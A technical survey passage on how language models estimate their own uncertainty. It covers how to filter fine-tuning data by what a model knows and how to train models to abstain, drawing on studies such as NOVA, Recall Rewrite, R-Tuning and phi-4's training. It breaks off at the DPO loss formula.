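The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed in meaning. Without grouping by meaning, the two ways of naming Lyon would count as different answers and raise the entropy to 1.28, making the model look less certain than it is.

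The easiest estimate to obtain is stated confidence, which is the model's own report of how likely its answer is to be right. In a variant, researchers prompt the model to judge a proposed answer and use the probability it assigns to the word "True".

### How well they work in small models

Researchers usually judge these estimates by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate wrong answers from correct ones perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

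*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic entropy with a probe on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations after the question to predict whether the answer will be correct. It needs labeled examples for training, but then works on questions without an answer key.

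| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

A model's stated confidence is a much worse guide to what it knows. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests and found AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, including models that scored no better than chance. Larger models looked better calibrated mainly because their accuracy rose closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size.

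The question format doesn't seem to be the reason. On open TriviaQA questions, *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B when the model reasons before stating its confidence.

A developer can rescale a model's stated confidence when it is too high, for example by treating every stated 95% as 40%. This can make the stated confidence match the model's accuracy on average. But Shen proves that a rescaling which keeps the answers in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it can't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

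Before each model answered a question, Yang, Wu and colleagues asked it how likely it was to be right. They scored each estimate by its average squared difference from avg@100, so lower is better. On TriviaQA, Olmo 3 7B's stated confidence scored 0.272, barely better than the 0.275 expected from random numbers, while a probe scored 0.110. On the harder SimpleQA Verified, Qwen3 8B's stated confidence scored 0.467, worse than the 0.311 for random numbers.

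A developer who has an answer key for only some of the data should probably label that part by avg@k and train a probe to label the rest. The developer should then check the probe on questions from the new source, since it may have learned patterns specific to the old one.

### Why repeated errors defeat agreement

Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not whether they are true. If a model has learned a common misconception, or strongly associates a name with the wrong city, it may give the same false answer every time. The agreement score is then perfect and the semantic entropy is zero, just as for a fact the model knows, and taking more samples does not reveal the error.

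Phillips and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3 4B. A substantial share of its TriviaQA answers had semantic entropy close to zero, and these included both correct answers and hallucinations. Suppose 100 answers have zero entropy and 20 are wrong. Even the strictest entropy threshold accepts all 100, so the error rate among accepted answers can't fall below 20%. The probe gave different scores to many of the answers with near-zero entropy, and combining it with entropy generally worked better than entropy alone.

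A supplied document can cause the same problem. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, ten questions with two contradictory sources each. A filter combined agreement among three answers, stability under rephrasing, and word overlap with the sources. It let through unsupported answers to seven of the ten questions because the models had consistently followed one source.

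Semantic entropy also poorly predicts whether a question has an answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on ten small models, its average AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions ranged from 0.42 to 0.60. One likely reason is that ten "I don't know" responses have zero entropy, so a consistent abstention gets the same score as a confident answer.

### Why a model answers despite a sign of ignorance

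An estimate of what a model knows doesn't show whether the model will answer or abstain accordingly. Moon tested this in 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state a confidence threshold in the question. When the prompt allowed only an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Adding the line about "I abstain" had a far larger effect, raising the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%.

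Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. The threshold still made almost no difference, with the models averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. Poor self-knowledge can't explain that result, because the models didn't have to estimate the probability themselves.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, published in September 2026, looks for an explanation inside the model. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin before each model began writing by subtracting the score of its top abstaining token from the score of its top answering token. They count 17 opening tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", as abstaining and all others as answering. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

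Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes it further. Each component adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could split the margin into a contribution from each one. To find the components that matter, they gave each of 72 to 87 candidates per model an adjustable gate and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate.

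Components whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close count as commitment-promoting, and those whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open count as abstention-promoting. Together they form the circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components. The names are relative, so a component that pushes toward answering on every question, but pushes harder on unanswerable ones, also counts as abstention-promoting.

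The researchers tested the circuit by removing and amplifying components. Removing the components that promote commitment lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components. Surprisingly, removing them also made most models abstain less, which suggests that these components carry much of the information about whether a question can be answered.

Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components cut the models' answer rate on unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised their refusal rate on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. The effect on unanswerable questions varied widely between models. The margins below are averages over the questions each model originally answered when it should have abstained.

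| Model | Unanswerable questions answered, before → after | Margin, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38% → 15% | +2.1 → −0.4 |
| Phi-4 mini | 35% → 14% | +2.4 → −0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% → 23% | +2.9 → +1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% → 26% | +10.9 → +8.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% → 41% | +11.8 → +7.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why the families differ, but the margins suggest a reason. Amplification lowered the margin by 3.8 for Gemma 3 4B and 2.5 for Qwen 3.5 4B, but Gemma started more than five times as far from zero, so its decision rarely changed. It is unclear why Gemma's margins are so large, and part of the gap may just reflect a different scale of token scores. Amplifying further didn't help. At ten times the normal output, Qwen 3.5 4B was back to answering 37% of the unanswerable questions.

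A small classifier that takes the circuit's contributions as input did better than amplification. It made the right decision on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. So the models contained information about when to abstain that their first token did not reflect, and a developer could use it without adding any facts to the model.

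The size of that gain depends on the labels, which are not entirely reliable. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) flagged 17.2% of the labels as suspicious in a version of KUQ, one of the three datasets in the circuit study. Some open-ended questions that deserve a careful answer are labeled unanswerable in that version. The circuit study's classifier matched 92% of the KUQ labels. If a similar share of the labels in that study's sample are wrong, the classifier must have learned some of the dataset's labeling patterns as well as the signs that a model doesn't know an answer.

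The circuit study leaves out questions that have an answer. For those, the TriviaQA probes are better evidence. They predicted from the question alone whether a small model's answer would be right, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.89. A small model therefore has some information, before it starts to write, about whether it will answer an ordinary factual question correctly, but not enough to abstain without mistakes.

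## Filtering the training data

Before pretraining, a model has not learned any facts, so the developer can't filter the data by what the model has learned and has to decide which facts should use its limited storage. Before fine-tuning, the model has learned some facts, and the developer can filter out examples that rely on facts it hasn't learned.

### How much a parameter can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial collections of facts and measured how much each model retained. The models retained at most about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers. The limit was the same when they stored each parameter in 8 bits, a common way to shrink a model for a phone.

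Later estimates of how much a model can store depend on what the researchers measured. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter, but they counted anything a model memorized from its training data, not only facts it could use in an answer. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorized random labels. Many developers fine-tune a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, instead of the whole model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2 bits per added parameter.

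At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. Storing which of 1,024 equally likely answers is correct takes 10 bits, so the model can store at most 200 million facts of that kind. The other estimates give 78 million and 360 million. The real number must be lower, because the parameters also have to store grammar, style and everything else the model learns from text.

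A model also needs a lot of training to fill its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Choosing facts for pretraining

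A model given more facts than it can hold may answer fewer questions correctly. Morris and colleagues found that as they enlarged the training set, the model memorized the same total amount but less about each item. Suppose a model can store an average of only 5 bits per 10-bit fact. If it spreads its storage evenly, it narrows each answer from 1,024 possibilities to 32 and guesses right about 3% of the time. If it stored half the facts completely and ignored the rest, it would get about 50% right.

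Ordinary training does not favor fully learning half of the facts over half-learning all of them. It minimizes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that when all facts appear equally often, the lowest achievable loss depends only on the total number of bits stored, so both outcomes reduce the loss equally.

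Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, show that accuracy falls short of what a model's capacity allows whenever the training facts contain more information than the model can hold. The shortfall is worse when a few facts are very common and most are rare. They prune the training data to reduce the number of facts the model has to store, using only the training loss to decide what to keep. A model trained on the pruned data memorized more facts about named entities than one trained normally and matched a model ten times its size.

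Ordinary web text in the training mix can also keep a small model from learning facts. Gu and colleagues invented biographies with five facts per person, such as birth date and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. They trained models of various sizes from scratch and tested whether each could complete sentences about the people. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people when the biographies made up 30% of the training text, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

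More training did not remove the threshold. With 320,000 people and a 20% share, a model with 70 million parameters saw each biography about 3,000 times and still had near-zero accuracy. Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a bag of fixed size. Each bit of capacity goes where it reduces the loss most, and below a certain frequency a fact is never worth the space. They derive how that frequency depends on model size M:

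threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The predicted exponent was 1.28, and the measured one was 1.15. At the measured value, a fact must appear about 14 times as often for a model one tenth the size to learn it. A small model trained with a recipe that works for a large one may therefore learn almost none of the same facts.

One solution is to discard some of the facts so that the rest appear more often. Gu and colleagues kept a random subset of the 1.28 million biographies and used only those to fill the share of training text reserved for biographies. The scores below still cover everyone in the full set, including those whose biographies were discarded.

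| Biographies kept | Accuracy on the full set |
|---|---|
| 100% | near 0% |
| 62.5% | near 0% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

The best result was very close to the point where learning collapsed, so a developer would be safer keeping somewhat less than the apparent optimum. A random cut also removes useful facts along with useless ones. A developer who knows what users will ask could keep the relevant facts and leave obscure ones to a search tool.

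Another solution is to state each fact in fewer tokens. Gu and colleagues added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation to Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. They kept biographical text at 10% of the training data and continued training a model with 410 million parameters. When the short entries had 10% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned twenty times as many. Discarding half the biographies instead gave a fourfold gain. The short entries cover only three kinds of fact. Real documents also vary more than invented biographies, so the thresholds in ordinary training data are probably less sharp.

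Removing duplicates can help or hurt recall. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews evidence that models do better on knowledge tests when the relevant names recur in training. It also reviews evidence that too much repetition harms performance and that careful deduplication often improves it. These findings are compatible if the developer removes copied pages but keeps independent statements of the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found that putting a page's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of its text significantly increased how much knowledge a model stored. The model can learn which sites are rich in facts and favor them.

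The right amount of repetition depends on model size too. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared different numbers of repetitions for medical and legal texts. For both, a model with 520 million parameters did better with fewer repetitions than had worked best for one with 80 million. But the paper measured loss on unseen text, and the number of repetitions that minimizes this loss may not be best for remembering individual facts.

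### Why new facts cause trouble in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning examples often come from human experts or larger models, so they contain facts the small model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such facts using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and closed-book questions built from Wikidata.

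The researchers first sampled 170 answers to each question. These came from ten different prompts, each producing one answer made of the most likely tokens and 16 random ones. They sorted the questions into four categories:

- **Highly known (24%):** the most likely answer was correct with every prompt.
- **Maybe known (23%):** the most likely answer was correct with some prompts.
- **Weakly known (17%):** only random answers were ever correct.
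- **Unknown (36%):** none of the 170 answers was correct.

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each fine-tuned model on other questions. The models always gave an answer, so every failure to answer correctly counts as a hallucination.

The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy on the test questions peaked at 43.0% after a few passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and its accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

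Across all the training runs, a simple formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower the score by about 4 points, which matches the measured drop. The harm also extended to question types that were not in the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are located can make a model worse at saying who founded a company. The coefficient for these question types was smaller, at −3.0.

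Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks. In this experiment it prevented most of the damage, and also removing the unknown examples made almost no further difference. When training instead ran for 50 passes over the data, removing them helped considerably. Unlike filtering, early stopping depends on finding the best point to stop. Gekhman and colleagues note that it may work less well when a model trains on many tasks at once, because that point may differ between tasks.

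The researchers also trained on each category separately, again with sets of equal size.

| Training examples | Accuracy, early stopping | Accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

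Facts the model only sometimes got right were better training examples than the facts it knew best. They taught it to retrieve other facts it sometimes got right, without lowering its accuracy on the best-known ones. A filter that keeps only facts the model always gets right is therefore too strict.

There are two main explanations for the harm. One is that the model learns to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its training examples answered such questions. The other is that learning new facts interferes with old ones. The second-to-last row of the table supports the interference explanation, because a model that had only learned to guess when it didn't know the answer would still have answered the highly known questions correctly. The two effects can occur together.

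### How NOVA selects examples

Gekhman and colleagues' method requires short answers that a program can check. Most fine-tuning data consists of longer replies to open-ended requests. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, designed a filter called NOVA for this kind of data. It works in five steps:

1. **Sample replies.** The base model writes ten replies to the prompt, with a few worked examples to show it the format.
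2. **Measure their spread (Internal Consistency Probing).** NOVA represents each reply by the model's internal activations at its last token. If the ten sets of activations are close together, the model probably knows the subject.
3. **Compare them with the training reply (Semantic Equivalence Identification).** A small language model groups the ten replies by meaning, as in semantic entropy, and finds the group that best matches the training reply. The score is that group's share of the ten. For example, a training reply that matches a group of three scores 0.3.
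4. **Score quality.** Dividing the result of step 3 by that of step 2 gives a familiarity score. A separate model then rates how well written the example is. Its training data was 3,751 examples that language experts had revised, and it learned to predict how much editing each one needed.
5. **Select.** NOVA ranks every example by familiarity and by quality, averages the two ranks, and keeps the top 5%, 10% or 15%.

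The paper is inconsistent about how to compute the spread in step 2, which matters to anyone reimplementing it. It defines the spread as an entropy, which requires the logarithms of the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, but its final formula adds up the eigenvalues themselves. With logarithms, the result can be negative, and dividing by a negative value in step 4 would put the ranking in the wrong order.

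The main tests used Llama 3 8B and two datasets, Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4, each with about 52,000 examples. Keeping 5% of either set leaves about 2,600. The table shows results for Alpaca-GPT4. The first score is the percentage of correct claims in 500 short biographies, and the second measures how well the model follows instructions on MT-Bench, a set of varied tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | Correct claims | Instruction following |
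|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by Nuggets, an earlier quality filter | 47.2% | 66.2 |
| Best 5% by NOVA | 50.5% | 64.6 |
| NOVA without the familiarity score | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| NOVA without the quality score | 55.6% | 48.6 |

NOVA raised the share of correct claims by 8.6 points, and the biographies contained slightly more claims than before. Every model answered every prompt, so the gain didn't come from abstention. But the best alternative, an existing filter that ignores familiarity, raised the share by 5.3 points, so NOVA's advantage over it is about 3 points. The paper doesn't test training on a random 5% of the data. Half of the NOVA model's claims about people were still false.

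The last two rows show that familiarity accounts for most of the reduction in hallucination, but that the model follows instructions much worse without the quality score. This is because requests with many good answers get a low familiarity score, even when the model has the knowledge to answer them. The example with the highest familiarity on Alpaca is a request for the opposite of "assured", with the reply "Doubtful." The one with the lowest is a request for five songs for a summer party, where ten good playlists will differ from one another even if the model knows every song.

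The gains shrank as the training set grew. On Alpaca, the share of correct claims was 50.3% with 5% of the examples, 46.8% with 10% and 45.9% with 15%, compared with 42.4% with the full set. NOVA also reduced hallucination in the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Qwen 2.

### Filtering claim by claim

NOVA keeps or drops a whole example, even when a long reply contains nine familiar claims and one unfamiliar one. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) filter individual claims instead. They call the general approach knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, and their main method is Recall Rewrite.

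A larger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each training reply into claims and marks those that require knowledge. It writes five questions about each marked claim, and the base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it replaces the reply with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

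One training reply included the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten answers from Qwen 3 4B gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of mass and energy combined. The rewritten reply keeps the definition of dark matter but omits the percentage, even though it was correct, because the filter is meant to match the training data to the model's knowledge.

Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,467 examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. For Qwen 3 4B, about 21% of the claims that required knowledge were unknown, and 302 replies became abstentions. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table compares Recall Rewrite with other ways of preparing the same data.

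| Training replies | Claims supported | Supported claims, total | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Written by the base model (FLAME) | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Written by the base model, false claims removed (Evidence Rewrite) | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Original, low-probability claims removed (UNIT) | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite, 100 abstentions | 43.9% | 2,989 | 66 |
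| Recall Rewrite, all 302 abstentions | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

The percentages cover only the biographies that each model attempted. The paper also reports FActScore, which treats an abstention as fully supported. Recall Rewrite raises this score from 34.1 to 76.4, but much of the increase comes from the model declining half the questions.

Most of these abstentions were justified. For 224 of the 252 people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. For example, the ordinary model described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer. When both models answered, the Recall Rewrite model made an average of 8.0 false claims, compared with 15.6 for the ordinary model, but it also made fewer true claims, 10.3 compared with 14.7.

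On a second test, covering 500 varied subjects, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. The method also raised the share for OLMo 3 7B, from 77.9% to 82.7% on varied subjects and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies.

These comparisons change several things at once, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Qwen 3 4B. They kept the prompts and the 302 abstentions the same and varied only the proportion of known claims in the other replies.

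| Known claims in training | Biography claims supported | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The training data for all three models included the same number of examples of abstaining, but only the first model abstained often. The other two were also trained on hundreds of replies asserting facts unknown to the model, which seems to have offset the effect of those examples. Replies with half their claims unknown did about as much harm as those with only unknown claims, so a filter that removes just some of the unfamiliar material may achieve little. The test used one model and one dataset, and the replies in the 0% version were somewhat shorter.

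### Deleting, rewriting or abstaining

A developer who finds an unfamiliar example can delete it, remove the unfamiliar part or replace the reply with an abstention. *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud* (2024) compared deletion, abstention and adding reference text to the prompt so that the model doesn't have to recall the fact. Abstention reduced hallucination most, reference text preserved helpfulness best, and deletion came between them on both measures.

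Becker and colleagues' results suggest the same ranking for abstention. With 100 abstentions in the training data, Recall Rewrite did no better on biographies than UNIT, which removes claims that the model assigns a low probability, and it kept far fewer correct claims. Recall Rewrite outperformed UNIT only with the full set of abstentions. Gekhman and colleagues likewise got better results from relabeling unknown examples "I don't know" than from training on the original answers. Removing unfamiliar claims makes a model less inclined to guess but doesn't teach it what to do instead.

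A model that writes its own training replies should in principle avoid unfamiliar facts, but it may also write false claims. That probably explains why FLAME did not help in Becker and colleagues' tests. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) got its best results on two 7-billion-parameter models by training each on its own replies, filtered using the model's own judgment of each claim. This worked better than filtering with outside evidence, and the gains were generally largest on rare subjects.

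Each kind of filtering has drawbacks. Deletion removes useful examples of tone, format and reasoning along with the fact. Rewriting leaves shorter, vaguer replies, and the Recall Rewrite model made about half as many correct claims in its biographies as the ordinary model. Abstentions can spread to requests that need no facts. GPT-5 mini replaced the reply to "Tell me a funny joke!" with an abstention, and the fine-tuned model later declined 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Seven of the 302 abstentions in the training data replaced replies from which the filter had removed nothing, and a simple rule would have prevented these.

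### Why each model needs its own filter

Becker and colleagues tested both of their base models on the same 39,853 claims, and classed 8,199 as unknown to Qwen 3 4B and 7,685 as unknown to OLMo 3 7B. The two sets of unknown claims may differ because the models were trained on different text, so the researchers published a separate training set for each model.

A filter built for one model can remove too little or too much when used for another. Data filtered for a large model will still contain many facts that a small model lacks. Data filtered for a small model will omit facts that a large model could have learned to use well, and any added abstentions will teach the large model to decline questions it can answer. The same problem arises when a developer continues pretraining a model after building the filter, since the model may have learned some of the facts it lacked.

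Making a new filter is fairly cheap for a small dataset. Recall Rewrite cost $44 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per example, plus the cost of running the base model. At that rate, the fees for a million examples would be about $12,700. NOVA needs no paid model, but it must generate ten replies per example.

### A filter applied to ten examples

Suppose a developer is preparing fine-tuning data for a model with 4 billion parameters. For each fact in a reply, the developer samples ten of the model's answers and treats the fact as unknown if two or fewer are correct. The threshold is low so that facts the model sometimes gets right stay in the data. The developer does not test replies that need no outside facts. The counts below are invented for illustration.

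| Prompt | Correct answers out of ten | Action |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Japan? | 10 | Keep |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 9 | Keep |
| What is the capital of Burkina Faso? | 5 | Keep |
| Write a Python function that reverses a string. | 9 (programs that run correctly) | Keep |
| Write a joke about a tax inspector. | Not tested | Keep |
| Summarize the paragraph below. | Not tested | Keep |
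| Tell me about the Eiffel Tower. | City 10, year completed 8, number of rivets 1 | Remove the rivets |
| How high is Ben Nevis, and who first climbed it? | Height 7, climber 0 | Give the height and abstain on the climber |
| Where was the composer Germaine Tailleferre born? | 0 | Replace with an abstention |
| Who won the 1926 Tour de France? | 0 | Replace with an abstention |

Six examples stay unchanged, two change in part and two become abstentions. Deleting every example with an unknown fact would have left only the six unchanged examples and lost the height of Ben Nevis and most of the Eiffel Tower reply. Requiring seven correct answers would also have removed the half-known fact about Burkina Faso, the kind that helped most in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

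The developer doesn't test requests for a joke or a playlist this way, because ten responses would all differ and a filter based on agreement would rate the example as unfamiliar. For factual questions, the developer compares the model's answers with the correct one, such as Lucien Buysse as the winner of the 1926 Tour de France, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

Suppose the developer reuses this data to train a 14-billion-parameter model that already names Buysse eight times out of ten. The abstention in the last row would train that model to decline a question it can usually answer, so the developer should sample the larger model's answers and restore the original reply.

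## Teaching abstention with examples and preference pairs

A developer can teach a model to abstain by training it on both questions it should answer and questions it should decline. Data filtering alone doesn't teach this.

### The procedure

1. **Label the questions.** Sample several answers to each question from the model that is about to be trained, and mark the question known or unknown.
2. **Keep the correct answers to known questions.** Without them, the model sees only abstentions and learns to abstain on everything.
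3. **Write abstentions for the unknown questions.** The wording should vary.
4. **Add questions about things that do not exist.** The right reply is always an abstention, so these need no labeling.
5. **Set the mixture.** Choose what share of the examples are abstentions, and add ordinary requests such as summaries and jokes.
6. **Train.** Start with supervised fine-tuning on the examples. Preference optimization can follow, using pairs of replies to the same questions.

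Step 5 matters most for small models. A small model gets most hard questions wrong, so if the developer uses every label, most of the examples will be abstentions.

### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this procedure on models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It asked each model every training question once and labeled the question certain if the answer matched the reference, and uncertain otherwise.

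In the main version of R-Tuning, every training example keeps its correct answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The model still answers every question, but also states whether it is sure. A second version, closer to later abstention training, replaces the answers to uncertain questions with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "The answer is unknown."

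The table compares the second version with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, using LLaMA 7B. ParaRel asks for simple facts, such as a person's citizenship, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The shares were calculated from the accuracy and answer rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Test questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
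| ParaRel, topics in the training set | Ordinary | 64% | 36% | 0% | +27 |
| | R-Tuning | 38% | 6% | 56% | +32 |
| ParaRel, new topics | Ordinary | 43% | 57% | 0% | −13 |
| | R-Tuning | 20% | 9% | 72% | +11 |
| MMLU, subjects in the training set | Ordinary | 33% | 67% | 0% | −34 |
| | R-Tuning | 4% | 5% | 90% | −1 |

On the familiar ParaRel topics, R-Tuning prevented 30 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 26 correct ones. Declining questions at random would have lost 53 correct answers to prevent the same number of wrong ones, so the model had learned something about which questions it could answer. On MMLU, R-Tuning prevented 62 wrong answers and lost 29 correct ones. Random declining would have lost 31, so the better net score on MMLU came almost entirely from answering fewer questions.

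Labeling each question from a single answer probably explains part of this. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of them right, and those questions are then labeled certain. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 21% on MMLU before training. After training, it attempted 6% of the questions and got 22% of those right.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on questions with false premises or invented concepts, such as how long a creature called Leogoteo lives. The second version declined at least 97% of them at every model size. But these test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

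### How Microsoft taught phi-4 to abstain

According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter phi-4 almost never abstained from answering before Microsoft trained it to. For example, it would make up a plausible answer when asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player.

Microsoft's researchers ran phi-4 several times on each trivia question from sets such as TriviaQA to estimate how often it answered correctly. For each question, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an abstention, an impossible variant of the question, and an abstention for that variant. For the abstentions, they asked GPT-4o to imagine a model that lacked the answer and couldn't look it up. The reply could include related facts that such a model might have learned.

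GPT-4o made impossible variants by changing a name, date or place. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become the same question about Edgar Greenwood. The result had to sound like a serious trivia question, and GPT-4o rated its quality from 1 to 5. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so the model being trained can't learn to use the phrasing as a cue to abstain and has to respond to the unfamiliar name.

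All the impossible questions became fine-tuning examples with abstentions as replies. The researchers' rules for the real questions work out as follows.

| Base model's sampled answers | Reply in fine-tuning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Correct answer | Correct answer over abstention |
| Mostly correct | Correct answer | Correct answer over abstention, and abstention over wrong answer |
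| Mostly wrong | Abstention | Correct answer over abstention, and abstention over wrong answer |
| All wrong | Abstention | Abstention over wrong answer |

The pairs used only the first five tokens of each reply. Phi-4 went through two rounds of preference optimization, mostly on mathematics, code and general requests. Data on unknown questions and safety together made up 3,000 of about 250,000 pairs in the first round (1.2%) and 43,842 of about 842,000 in the second (5.2%).

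OSS Report's *phi 4* gives the shares of wrong and declined SimpleQA answers at the start and end of this training. The other rows are derived from these shares.

| | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Wrong | 90.0% | 15.8% |
| Declined | 3.2% | 81.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 97% | 16% |
| Net score | −83 | −13 |

Per thousand questions, phi-4 gave 742 fewer wrong answers and 37 fewer correct ones. It lost more than half of its correct answers, but only one for every 20 wrong answers it avoided. Declining the same number of questions at random would have lost 56 correct answers. The technical report notes that some of the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses, and losing those doesn't mean the model lost knowledge.

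The final model was right on only 16% of the questions it attempted, up from 7%. At that accuracy, declining every question would have given it a better net score of zero. Phi-4 also still invented biographies for some plausible names when asked "Who is X?"

The share of declined questions rose during training. The technical report gives SimpleQA scores of 3.7 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.9 after the first round of preference optimization and 3.0 at the end. It describes these as F1 scores, which combine accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. But the final shares above would give an F1 of about 5.2, so the scores are more likely plain accuracy. If so, most of the drop in correct answers happened during supervised fine-tuning, and the preference pairs caused very little of it. These results come from phi-4's full training, and Microsoft didn't publish a version without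 the abstention data, so the effect of that data alone is uncertain.

Phi-4 was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, phi-3, which scored 7.6. Microsoft accepted the lower score because it considered the new behavior, abstention, better for users.

### The preference loss

Phi-4's preference training used a method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually called DPO. For each pair of replies to a prompt, training reduces this loss:

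loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p(better) / p₀(better)) − ln(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

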